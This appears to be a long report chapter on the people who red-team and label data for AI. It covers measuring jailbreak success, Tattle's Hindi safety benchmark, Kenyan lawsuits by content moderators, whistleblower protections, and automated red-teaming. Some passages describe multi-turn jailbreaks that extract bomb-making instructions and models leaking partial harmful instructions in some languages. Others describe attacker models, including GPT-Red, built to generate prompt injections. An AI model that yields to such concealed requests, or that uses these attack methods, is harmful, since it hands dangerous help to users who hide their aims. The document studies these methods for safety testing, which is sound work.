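In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. On model A, it misses more successes than it wrongly counts (true positive rate 0.76, false positive rate 0.16), while on model B it wrongly counts more than it misses (true positive rate 0.90, false positive rate 0.30). The measured success rates are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, although the models are equally vulnerable.

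### One request, eight success rates

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write a message that will scare his ex-girlfriend into answering him. A tester makes this request 100 times in English and 100 times in Hindi, then does the same again with the request spread over five turns of friendly conversation. She counts the successes under two categories. For harassment, any message meant to frighten the woman counts. For violent crime, only a message that threatens violence does. Her results might look like this:

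| How she asks | Harassment | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| English, one turn | 10% | 4% |
| Hindi, one turn | 20% | 8% |
| English, five turns | 30% | 12% |
| Hindi, five turns | 45% | 18% |

The figures are invented, but every cell describes the same model and purpose. A developer could report 4% and a critic 45% without either of them lying. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If the tester makes the English one-turn request five times and counts the attempt as a success when any reply is harassing, the rate rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

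The choice of harm categories can make a model look less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues found this when they examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study. Some categories had attack success rates of 80% or more without any jailbreak, but they included harmless questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities. They also gave a Llama model each of the 160 prompts 50 times, on a setting that makes its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, compared with 88% for the original study's best jailbreak, which was scored by a slightly different judge.

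Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere gave two models the same prompts in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with overall results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The gap depended on the type of harm, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The institutes concluded that literal translation isn't good enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture.

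*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 recent models in Chinese and English, in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. The models were generally less safe in Chinese and in longer conversations. The rate of unsafe replies ranged from 2% to 33% on ordinary harmful requests and standard jailbreaks, but eight of the models exceeded 40% when the request was hidden in a complicated writing task. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had language models write the prompts and scoring rules, and people checked samples.

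These results suggest that studying only single-turn attacks, as 19 of the 22 interviewees had done, is risky. One of the other three explained that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them after several turns that conceal the purpose.

### Tattle's slur list

Tattle makes tools and datasets to counter misinformation, hate and gender-based abuse online, including Uli, a browser plug-in that hides abusive words on social media. For an early dataset behind the plug-in, activists and researchers of marginalised genders who had encountered or responded to abuse defined gendered abuse and labelled the data, according to *The Uli Dataset* (2023).

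*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) examines what happened when Tattle extended this approach. Lead author Srravya Chandhiramowuli followed the group from April to December 2024, joined its online meetings and Slack channels, and did 12 interviews with contributors and staff.

The first project was a list of slurs, which had grown to more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. In April 2024 Tattle held weekly one-hour video calls with people from four feminist media organisations. Eight to ten people at a time added words to a shared spreadsheet and noted how severe each one was, whether people also used it casually, and what made it offensive. A list without these notes is of limited use, because many words are insulting only in certain places or when certain people say them. One person quoted in Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024)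 said slurs can change from one Indian city to the next.

The contributors also changed the categories. Tattle's labels covered gender, caste, religion, class, disability and several other grounds for abuse. Contributors pointed out that some sexual insults against women also demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested adding "profession". Workers on labelling platforms normally have to choose from the existing labels.

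### Two thousand prompts in Hindi

The second project was a safety benchmark for language models. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics that develops benchmarks, wanted to extend its English safety tests to other languages. It chose Tattle from more than 20 applicants to write 2,000 prompts in Hindi as a pilot.

Tattle brought together 23 contributors (its own report counts 24), including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers, psychologists and researchers. Many belonged to communities that often face abuse, or worked closely with them. They met in six online workshops of up to 90 minutes and discussed real cases and stereotypes in small groups before writing anything. Anyone uncomfortable with a shared document could contribute by talking, or send prompts to a staff member on WhatsApp.

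Control over the definitions was divided, as Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) makes clear:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The overall list of harms and the quality criteria | MLCommons |
| Hate as the first subject | Tattle |
| Sex-related crimes as the second subject | Contributors, by a vote on five options |
| What counted as a sex-related crime | Tattle, which revised MLCommons's definition after contributors objected |
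| Whether each prompt fitted the subject | Tattle's staff |

The contributors' objections helped broaden the second subject, which MLCommons described as sex-related crimes. Indian law doesn't treat marital rape as a crime and defines rape as something a man does to a woman, so a strictly legal definition would have left out serious abuse. Contributors wanted to base the definition on violence and power instead, and Tattle told them to include any act they thought was or should be a crime.

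They also challenged a rule that treats factual answers about crimes as safe. In India it is illegal to identify a rape victim or reveal the sex of a foetus, and many people have searched online for victims' names. A correct answer can therefore cause serious harm. Tattle added prompts that ask for such facts.

MLCommons had shown Tattle some Hindi prompts from another vendor. The hate prompts were plainly translated from American English. They were too formal, and several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. Tattle's contributors instead wrote about caste, tribal identity, Muslims and people from the north-east of the country.

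Some of what contributors knew didn't fit the benchmark. They noticed that a chatbot might answer a question about domestic violence by recommending helplines in other countries. The benchmark's rules don't count this reply as unsafe, even though it is useless to a woman in India.

The counts in Tattle's report add up to 2,014 prompts. Contributors wrote 852 of them in full, or about 42%, which is less than the dataset's description might suggest. Staff produced most of the rest by turning stereotypes into prompts, filling in templates and writing their own. For the sexual-violence set, staff also used a language model, which wrote 17 prompts entirely and helped with others. There wasn't enough time or money for contributors to review one another's prompts. Contributors influenced nearly everything in the dataset, but staff made the final decisions about what to include.

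Participants found the work emotionally taxing, especially the sessions on sexual violence. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues write that Tattle held workshops no more than once a week to limit exposure, but Tattle reports that the last three took place within twelve days and that the short interval made them harder. Tattle offered counselling afterwards, and some contributors used it.

### What is lived experience worth?

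Campaigners for data workers usually demand a minimum or living wage. A living wage is based on what a person needs, so it doesn't settle Tattle's question of how much to pay someone for knowledge she has gained by being abused or by helping people who were. It also isn't much help in setting pay for a job that lasts about nine hours.

Tattle has paid contributors in more than one way. For an early dataset of about 8,000 tweets, it paid by the task so people could take as long as they liked. For the Hindi benchmark, it paid for time, so a person who talked for an hour and wrote nothing still earned the full amount. Contributors told the researchers they had no strong preference.

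Everyone who worked on the benchmark earned 1,200 rupees an hour, about $13.50. Fewer people came than Tattle had budgeted for, so at the end it shared out the leftover money at 932 rupees per workshop. That raised the total for a 90-minute session to 2,732 rupees, or about $20.50 an hour.

Contributors were paid a flat rate, though their financial circumstances differed. An assistant professor with a secure salary saw the money as a gift or prize, but recognised that others might not. Some contributors were freelancers or on short contracts, and could lose paid work by attending an evening workshop. Most of those interviewed were satisfied with the rate, but they had already accepted it. One author and technology policy consultant who had worked with Tattle before declined to join, having expected higher pay.

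Funders considered the approach expensive, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues write that Tattle was unlikely to win money for a larger dataset on these terms. The founder of a data work firm told them that new companies underbid everyone else, so firms that want to pay fairly lose contracts. Yet the contributors' pay was small by the standards of AI development. If all 23 had attended all six workshops, they would have received about $4,200 in total, or roughly $2 for each finished prompt, slightly more than Anthropic's crowdworkers earned per conversation in 2022. The $2 figure understates the cost of Tattle's method because it omits the staff who ran the workshops and wrote more than half of the prompts. Their time probably accounted for much of the cost.

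Tattle also considered paying contributors a share of future income, like royalties. That would link their reward to the value of the data, but it requires income to share and a record of who contributed what. Crediting contributors is cheaper. Tattle's report names them and includes short biographies of most, whereas people who write attacks through a data work platform usually remain anonymous.

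### Who controls the dataset afterwards?

A slur list goes out of date quickly because people invent new insults and coded terms. Someone has to keep it current and decide who may use it. Social media companies have many users in India but little expertise in the abuse that occurs there, so the list could be valuable to them. Tattle could give the list away in the hope that more platforms would use it. It could charge companies, but then it would start to resemble an ordinary data vendor. Or it could refuse to share the list with companies that had ignored the problem for years.

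Uli's word list is already open source. Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* reports that platform safety teams use the data behind Uli. Users can write to Tattle to argue for removing a word, but copies that companies have already downloaded would be difficult to recall.

Other groups have written licences to keep more control. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mention the Kaitiakitanga License from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, and two recent licences for African data, Esethu and NOODL. All three are meant to discourage companies from taking a community's language data and giving nothing back.

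Collective control was hard to arrange at Tattle partly because most contributors didn't ask for it. Some were journalists who had faced physical violence, and online abuse was not their most urgent problem. Contributors generally thought Tattle should handle decisions about platforms. When pressed, most preferred to give the companies the data for free if it might protect women and queer people even slightly. One contributor called this unfair but added that it was "the reality that we've always lived in". Only one contributor, who had worked on an earlier Tattle dataset as a researcher, questioned the licence and argued for more independent control.

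Most contributors want Tattle to make the decisions itself and hand the data over, which is awkward for anyone who believes that contributors should govern a dataset. Tattle could insist on a governing committee, but that would require more unpaid time from busy people, or more money to pay them. However, people who have never had any influence over a platform may settle for very little, so their consent is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair.

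### Repair as a change in who answers to whom

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interpret these problems through the work of Margaret Walker, a feminist philosopher who writes about reparations for war, slavery and other injustices. For Walker, the purpose of reparative justice is to end the neglect, erasure or contempt that victims face after a wrong, rather than to undo the wrong itself, which is usually impossible.

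Those responsible must therefore acknowledge that the wrong happened and what kind of wrong it was, and recognise how it harmed and insulted the victim. They must also accept that the victim deserves repair and that they are obliged to attempt it. Money given as a favour would not be enough, because the giver could stop at any time and would have admitted nothing. Walker thinks repair creates a relationship in which the injured person is entitled to demand an explanation and those responsible have to respond.

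On this view, filling a gap in a dataset is not enough to count as repair. Suppose a platform has left casteist abuse online for years because its filter didn't recognise the words. Dalit activists supply the words, and the filter improves. Fewer people suffer abuse in future, but the platform hasn't admitted any failure, and the activists, who have done some of its work, have no more right to question it than before. For repair, the activists and the people they represent would need the standing to hold the platform to account.

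Meta's Trusted Partner programme shows how participation can fall short. Meta presented it as a way for organisations that represent vulnerable users to help improve safety. A review in which some of the partners took part found that the programme was short of resources and relied on partners to do the work and bear the risk of reporting abuse, without a commitment from Meta to act.

Walker gives a reason why the people who were harmed should be able to hold the actor to account. Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't settle who should have that power.

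### How far does one case carry the argument?

Chandhiramowuli worked as a researcher on the benchmark she studied. She helped to define its two subjects and refine the workshops, and Tattle's report lists her as a member of the project team. She and her co-authors showed Tattle a draft and used its comments. They are open about this, and her position gave her access to discussions about money and licences that an outsider might never have heard. But she was partly assessing her own work, and contributors may have been reluctant to criticise it to her.

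The study is most convincing when it reports difficulties, because neither she nor Tattle had much reason to invent them. It is weaker evidence that the method produces better tests. Neither the study nor Tattle's report compares how models respond to the contributors' prompts and to the vendor's translated ones. A fairly simple experiment could make that comparison by giving both sets to the same models and having Hindi speakers who don't know where the prompts came from judge the replies.

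The project was also tiny. Twenty-three people can't represent hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers, as Tattle acknowledges, and participants wanted more trans and queer contributors. Larger versions may be possible. AIKosh, an Indian government platform for AI resources, describes a project, Sanmati, in which women help design the rules for identifying gender bias and then label data in their own languages. But a workshop in which everyone can reopen a definition becomes harder to run as more people join, and every change to a definition makes the results less comparable with those in other languages.

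MLCommons, which brings together companies that build AI, funded the pilot and set its categories, deadline and budget. Tattle could criticise the framework at length in its published report, but MLCommons was free to ignore the criticism and commission something cheaper next time. By Walker's standard, paying for the pilot was not repair, because nobody acknowledged a wrong or accepted an obligation.

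It is also unclear who would owe the repair. People who post abuse are the first wrongdoers. Platforms that neglected Indian languages also bear considerable responsibility, but a developer that has just released its first Hindi chatbot may have harmed nobody yet. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues want shared standards that would let the people most affected by AI hold companies accountable, but they don't say which body would enforce them. They present their argument as a research agenda, not a policy proposal.

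The projects made Tattle more answerable to its contributors. When they questioned its definitions, Tattle explained itself and changed them. The developers did not become more answerable. A licence could in principle require any company that uses the prompts to publish its results and reply to the contributors' questions, but a company would agree only if it wanted the data badly enough. MLCommons already had Hindi prompts from another vendor. A developer that disliked Tattle's terms could instead test its model on translated questions about American prejudices, and might well get a better score.

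## Can workers hold AI developers to account?

Tattle's contributors could question Tattle, but they had no way to make a developer answer them. Other workers have tried to force companies to answer through courts, regulators, unions and the press. They have got furthest in Kenya, where judges have made Meta, the owner of Facebook, defend itself against content moderators employed by its contractor. Data workers have brought fewer cases, mostly against vendors, and hardly anyone has sued over red-teaming.

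### Kenya, 2022 to 2024: can the moderators sue Meta?

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, the vendor whose staff also labelled text for OpenAI. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists his allegations as human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and violations of workers' privacy and dignity. A month later the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him talking to the press, arguing that he might prejudice the case. About 80 nonprofit organisations supported him.

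Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers pointed out that the company offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Permission to serve the court papers on Meta abroad did not come until January 2024.

A second group sued in March 2023, after Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation hub. Reports of the number of claimants range from 43 to 187, probably because more people joined. The claimants alleged that Sama dismissed them unfairly and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. Some told the Associated Press that they were paid about $414 a month to watch horrific material eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in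 Kenyan court*. Meta and Sama defended their employment practices.

The moderators' most quoted victory came in June 2023, when Justice Byram Ongaya held that Facebook was their "true employer", as reported in Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the claimants and so isn't neutral, thinks the ruling was probably a world first. Ongaya ordered Sama to halt the redundancies and keep paying the moderators, and Facebook to provide them with medical and psychological care. But these were interim orders, meant to hold until the court decided the case.

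The two sides entered confidential mediation that August under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the companies of buying time. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. But the judge said the case would get priority if the parties didn't settle, according to DW's *Kenya*.

Meta lost again in September 2024, when the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed in Kenya. The court did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. It is also unclear how much money the moderators are seeking. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* reports that the 187 moderators want that amount, or about $8.6 million each, but Nothias gives the same figure for a fund sought in a separate case over hate speech in Ethiopia.

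### Kenya in 2026: a ruling, new claims and a liquidation

The next rulings in both cases were due on 12 February 2026, but Justice Nduma Nderi postponed them (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026). In late April the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama (Ground News' *Kenya*, 2026). That ruling may be another step forward rather than a final award, since in November Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, still described the dispute as a test of whether Meta can step back from the welfare of people it never formally employed.

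Thirty former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million, or roughly $930,000 each) over trauma and exploitation, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, under a code name, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who didn't obey. No court has yet tested these allegations.

On 16 April, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract that Sama had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). This was more than a third of the roughly 3,000 people Fairwork had counted there a year earlier. Most of those laid off were probably data workers, because Sama had stopped doing content moderation in 2023. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) reports that Meta had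 already paused the work in March, after allegations that workers had to view private footage from its smart glasses, including people in bathrooms. If so, some of the people who lost their jobs had been made to watch the footage.

On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) revealed in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits in a letter to its creditors. Losing the Meta contract probably hurt the company too, so the lawsuits may be only part of the explanation.

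The liquidation makes Meta's position much more important to anyone with a claim, because Meta can pay. A worker who wins against a company in liquidation has to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

### When does a client answer for a contractor's workers?

Whether Meta must pay depends mainly on who employed the moderators. Sama hired them, signed their contracts and paid their wages, so Meta's lawyers say Sama was the employer. The moderators' lawyers point to Meta's control over the work. Ongaya's provisional answer relied partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software to review posts.

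The same reasoning could apply to a developer that buys data work. If the developer writes the labelling guidelines, makes workers use its software, sets their hourly targets and can have individuals removed from the project, it is directing their work much as an employer would, even if another company pays them. A developer that buys a finished dataset from a catalogue does none of this, and many arrangements fall in between.

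A test based on control can discourage clients from protecting workers. A client that caps workers' hours on disturbing material, or insists that a vendor provide counselling, strengthens the argument that it is their employer, so its lawyers may advise it to ask fewer questions about working conditions. One solution is to require large companies to check how their suppliers treat workers, regardless of how closely they supervise the work, as France has required of its largest companies since 2017.

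In a Barcelona court in September 2026, Meta again argued that it was not the employer of outsourced content moderators. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the vendor Telus laid off 2,062 people there in 2025, after Meta ended its moderation contract. The main unions agreed to the redundancy package, but a smaller one, FIST, sued both companies to cancel the dismissals, which it called retaliation. FIST says more than half of the workers had started legal action because their wages varied with the language they worked in. Meta's lawyer said its relationship with the Telus subsidiary was "purely commercial", and both companies said the layoffs were for economic reasons. The court gave no date for its decision.

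Whatever that court decides, the Barcelona and Nairobi cases share a weakness. A client can end a contract while workers are still suing, and a judge may find it hard to tell retaliation from an ordinary business decision, because the timing of the layoffs doesn't prove either.

Closing a content review centre can also affect whether people harmed by a platform can sue its owner. The case about Ethiopia concerns Facebook posts, including some that named a chemistry professor, Meareg Amare, before a group of men shot him dead in 2021. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. Sama stopped that work three months later. Because the centre had allowed victims to sue in Kenya, a company that wanted to avoid such suits would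 have a reason to put its next centre somewhere else.

### The Kenyan government's response

Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and it has sided with the companies. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representatives that the law had been changed and nobody would be able to take them to court again, according to Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*. In fact, the law had not been changed, and people could still take Sama to court.

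The law had not changed, as the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill had been published only the month before and did not have its first reading in the Senate until March 2025. The bill wouldn't have protected Sama anyway. Its text, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), makes an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" in relation to the contract. The company could not defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work.

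The bill would therefore help Meta and give Sama more responsibility. It also requires outsourcing companies to make sure workers have the tools they need, even if another company owns those tools. This could weaken part of Ongaya's reasoning, since Meta's lawyers could argue that using a client's software is normal in outsourcing and is weak evidence of who the employer is. But no clause expressly forbids a worker from suing the client, so a court might still find both companies responsible.

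Aaron Cheruiyot, the senator who sponsored the bill, said it would make Kenya more attractive to investors while keeping to Kenya's labour laws (Kenyans.co.ke). He said industry had asked for the changes in it. Mutemi opposed the bill at a press conference in August 2025, alongside representatives of the moderators and of data workers (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). Tech workers then petitioned the High Court, arguing that the Senate had passed the bill unconstitutionally after heavy lobbying by technology companies (Nderi, 2025, *Kenya*).

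The bill's status is uncertain. Mzalendo, which tracks the Kenyan parliament, dates the Senate's third reading to 7 August 2025 and records no presidential assent. Otieno and colleagues write that parliament approved the changes in August 2026, which could be a later vote or a mistake about the year.

The existing cases may survive even if the bill becomes law. Kivuva, summarising a *Time* article for a Kenyan technology mailing list, notes that they rest on constitutional rights as well as employment law. Future claimants would be worse off under the bill. Had it been in force throughout, a data worker at Sama with a strong claim for unpaid wages would have had one clear defendant, Sama itself, which is now in liquidation.

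### Data workers in court

The Kenyan lawsuits are about content moderation, and the people who labelled text for OpenAI at Sama have not had a comparable case heard in court. Four of them petitioned Kenya's parliament in July 2023 to investigate the work. A petition can lead to questions and a report, but it can't secure back pay for the workers.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators who had worked for its contractors in the United States and said the work had damaged their mental health. More than 11,000 people were eligible, so the average was under $5,000 each before legal fees. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case was settled, the court did not rule on whether a client owes a duty of care to its contractors' staff.

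Data workers in the United States have mainly sued vendors. In December 2024 and January 2025, two former workers brought separate claims against Scale AI in California. Both alleged that the company had wrongly treated them as independent contractors and underpaid them. Another worker brought a similar claim against Surge AI, a competitor, in May 2025.

California's employment test favours workers who claim to be employees. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that she is free from its control, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade. A vendor can often cite flexible hours as evidence of the first, but it will struggle to prove the second because producing data is its business. A worker who wins gains an employee's rights, which may include pay for some of the hours spent waiting or training.

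A third case against Scale, also from January 2025, comes closest to a lawsuit by red-teamers. Six people who had worked on Scale's projects alleged that they had to write and assess prompts about subjects such as murder, suicide and child abuse, and that they suffered depression, anxiety and symptoms of PTSD. They said Scale had not warned them properly about the work or given them enough support. Scale answered that it gives advance notice of sensitive content, lets people opt out at any time and offers wellness programmes.

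To win, these workers would have to prove that the task caused their symptoms and that Scale should have done more to prevent them. Causation is hard to prove when nobody assessed the workers' health before they started, and researchers face the same problem. The second point may depend on details such as whether Scale had other tasks for people who opted out, which its logs would show.

All three Scale cases began as allegations against a vendor, and a win would not by itself require a developer to do anything. Vendors' terms also often require workers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, so other workers may never hear about a win.

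### What regulators can do

A regulator can spare workers the cost and risk of a lawsuit, but only if it pursues the case. The US Department of Labor investigated whether Scale was complying with federal wage law, then dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

Workers in Europe have tried using data protection law. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, brought five complaints against Scale AI over how its Outlier platform tracks its workers. Euronews' *Why should big tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) puts the number of Outlier workers at 900,000 worldwide. Scale denies the accusations, and no authority has ruled on the complaints.

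Data protection law is especially useful to this workforce because it protects people whether or not they are employees. A freelancer can demand a copy of the data a platform holds about her and challenge some decisions made entirely by software. Data requests can also produce evidence for other disputes. Oyange and his co-authors used them to obtain moderators' missing contracts. A data protection authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine goes to the state, so a worker who wants compensation must claim it separately. Most of Outlier's workers outside Europe will find the law difficult to use.

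The EU's Platform Work Directive deals more directly with working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so there is almost no experience of it yet. It covers platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work done in the EU, including work done entirely online, wherever the platform is based. An annotator in Lisbon working for an American platform should therefore be covered, but one doing the same tasks in Nairobi won't be.

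The directive presumes that a platform worker is an employee when the facts point to direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithmic management also protect people who really are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. The Outlier worker who lost access for three months would have had a much stronger position under these rules.

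The directive regulates the platform that organises the work, so it does not make the developer responsible. Someone who labels data in a vendor's office on an ordinary employment contract may get no new protection from it.

A global standard is further off. In June 2025 the member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, decided that its planned standard on platform work should be a binding convention with a more detailed recommendation attached, and left the final negotiation for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one could not bind any country before mid-2027. It would bind Kenya only if Kenya ratified it, and Kenya's president has been promising outsourcing companies fewer lawsuits.

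### Unions and associations

Workers have gained a public voice by organising, but very few contracts. Moderators in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union in May 2023, while their lawsuits were under way. Data workers have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then start a second job writing messages as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He told Koebler (2026) in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that he developed insomnia and PTSD and lost the ability to be intimate with his wife.

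The association wants better pay, mental health care and benefits, and an end to what Koebler calls draconian non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. It has also campaigned against the outsourcing bill.

Bargaining is harder, because a Kenyan employer only has to recognise a union that represents a simple majority of the employees the union could organise. Organisers at Sama at least knew where those employees worked. A freelancer who labels images for three foreign platforms has no workplace in which to form a majority, and may not legally have an employer. An association can still advise her, speak for her in public and lobby parliament.

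A Kenyan court ruled in 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports that the country's main union federation welcomed the decision. The ruling should be most useful where the client company already has an agreement with its own staff, as a factory or a bank might. A foreign developer with no unionised staff in Kenya has no such agreement for data workers to share.

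An American case shows how easily a client can outlast a union. In April 2023, workers in Texas employed through the contractor Cognizant to work on YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to unionise. The National Labor Relations Board decided that Google and Cognizant jointly employed them, and in January 2024 it ordered both companies to bargain. Google refused and appealed. Cognizant's contract with Google expired within weeks, and the workers lost their jobs.

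Workers can organise in some ways without formal recognition. Turkopticon lets people on Mechanical Turk rate the clients who post tasks, so others can avoid clients who refuse to pay. It can't set wages, but clients with a bad reputation can lose workers. This works because Mechanical Turk workers deal with clients directly. Workers can't rate a client whose name the vendor keeps secret.

Moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025. The alliance could make it harder for a client to avoid an organised workforce by moving the work elsewhere, if the unions in both places can agree on what to demand.

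### Who can afford to speak out?

*AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. He thus accepted much of Coxon's warning, but not his verdict on the company.

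David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Both men drew wide attention, and Robinson's former employer answered him, but neither departure gave anyone the power to check that answer. Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because he knew how the reports were written. His former employer could still choose how much of it to address.

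Developers have given departing employees financial reasons to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked them to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Contractors are unlikely to own shares, but they have usually signed non-disclosure agreements, and a vendor can stop sending them tasks.

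The law also treats the two differently:

| Protection | Developer's employee | Contractor working through a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| US right to discuss pay and conditions with colleagues | Yes, unless she is a manager or supervisor | Not if she is an independent contractor |
| California's SB 53, on reports of catastrophic risk | Yes, if her job involves managing such risks | No |
| US immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or lawyer, to report a suspected crime or other breach of law | Yes | Yes |
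| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, on the subjects it lists | Yes, on the subjects it lists |

SB 53, the California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, also forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, and only reports to officials or people inside the company, so it would not cover an interview with a newspaper. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 proposed protecting contractors too.

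The immunity for trade secrets is broader, because it covers any individual. It stops a company from suing a worker for revealing the secret, but it doesn't stop a vendor from ending her work. Retaliation would be difficult to prove, because tasks often run out for ordinary reasons.

The EU's whistleblower directive suits this workforce best. It protects the self-employed, volunteers and people who work for a company's subcontractors and suppliers, so it could cover a vendor's red-teamer in Dublin or an unpaid participant in a public exercise. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. But it applies only to listed areas of EU law, such as product safety and data protection. It mostly doesn't cover low pay and unpaid hours unless a member state has added them.

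These gaps affect the safety of models as well as the workers. An employee in California and a vendor's contractor might each get usable instructions for a biological weapon from an unreleased model, and believe the developer intends to ignore the result. The employee can report this to the attorney general, and SB 53 forbids her employer to punish her for doing so. The contractor can report it in confidence without being sued for revealing the developer's secrets, but she may never be offered another task.

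## Will automation end this work?

Developers had automated much of the work of red-teaming AI and producing its data by late 2026, but people still wrote the scenarios and settled the definitions, and outside testers caught failures that developers' own tests had missed. Vendors have laid off many workers, though the reasons they gave didn't include automation. Concerns about this workforce may still be temporary if models can attack, grade and label for one another. Developers then wouldn't need to pay anyone to write threatening messages, and the jobs might disappear just as a union contract or counselling programme arrived.

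### How models attack, grade and label

In the simplest kind of automated red-teaming, one model writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again. Anthropic describes its version in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The attacker is a model without the usual refusals, instructed to behave like a human red-teamer. It can call the target model up to 400 times, sees when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack worked, for example whether the files in a directory are now encrypted.

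OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old tricks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. It specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 because human red-teamers can't produce enough varied examples. GPT-Red replaces the person who invents and types the attacks, but someone still has to decide what the attacker may control and what counts as success.

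Model-written feedback replaces the worker who picks the better of two replies. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own replies to fit them. The model then chooses between pairs of replies, and the reward model learns from these choices as it would from a worker's. One researcher in *Organization Matters*, the Chinese interview study, liked the method because a developer can quickly change the principles when the law changes. With human feedback, the developer might have to pay people to redo thousands of comparisons. Anthropic's first version still relied on people to judge which replies were helpful, and it used tens of thousands of hostile prompts that people had written.

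Models can also build whole datasets, which analysts and data curators would otherwise do. They search for sources, write code that turns records into labelled examples, and review the result.

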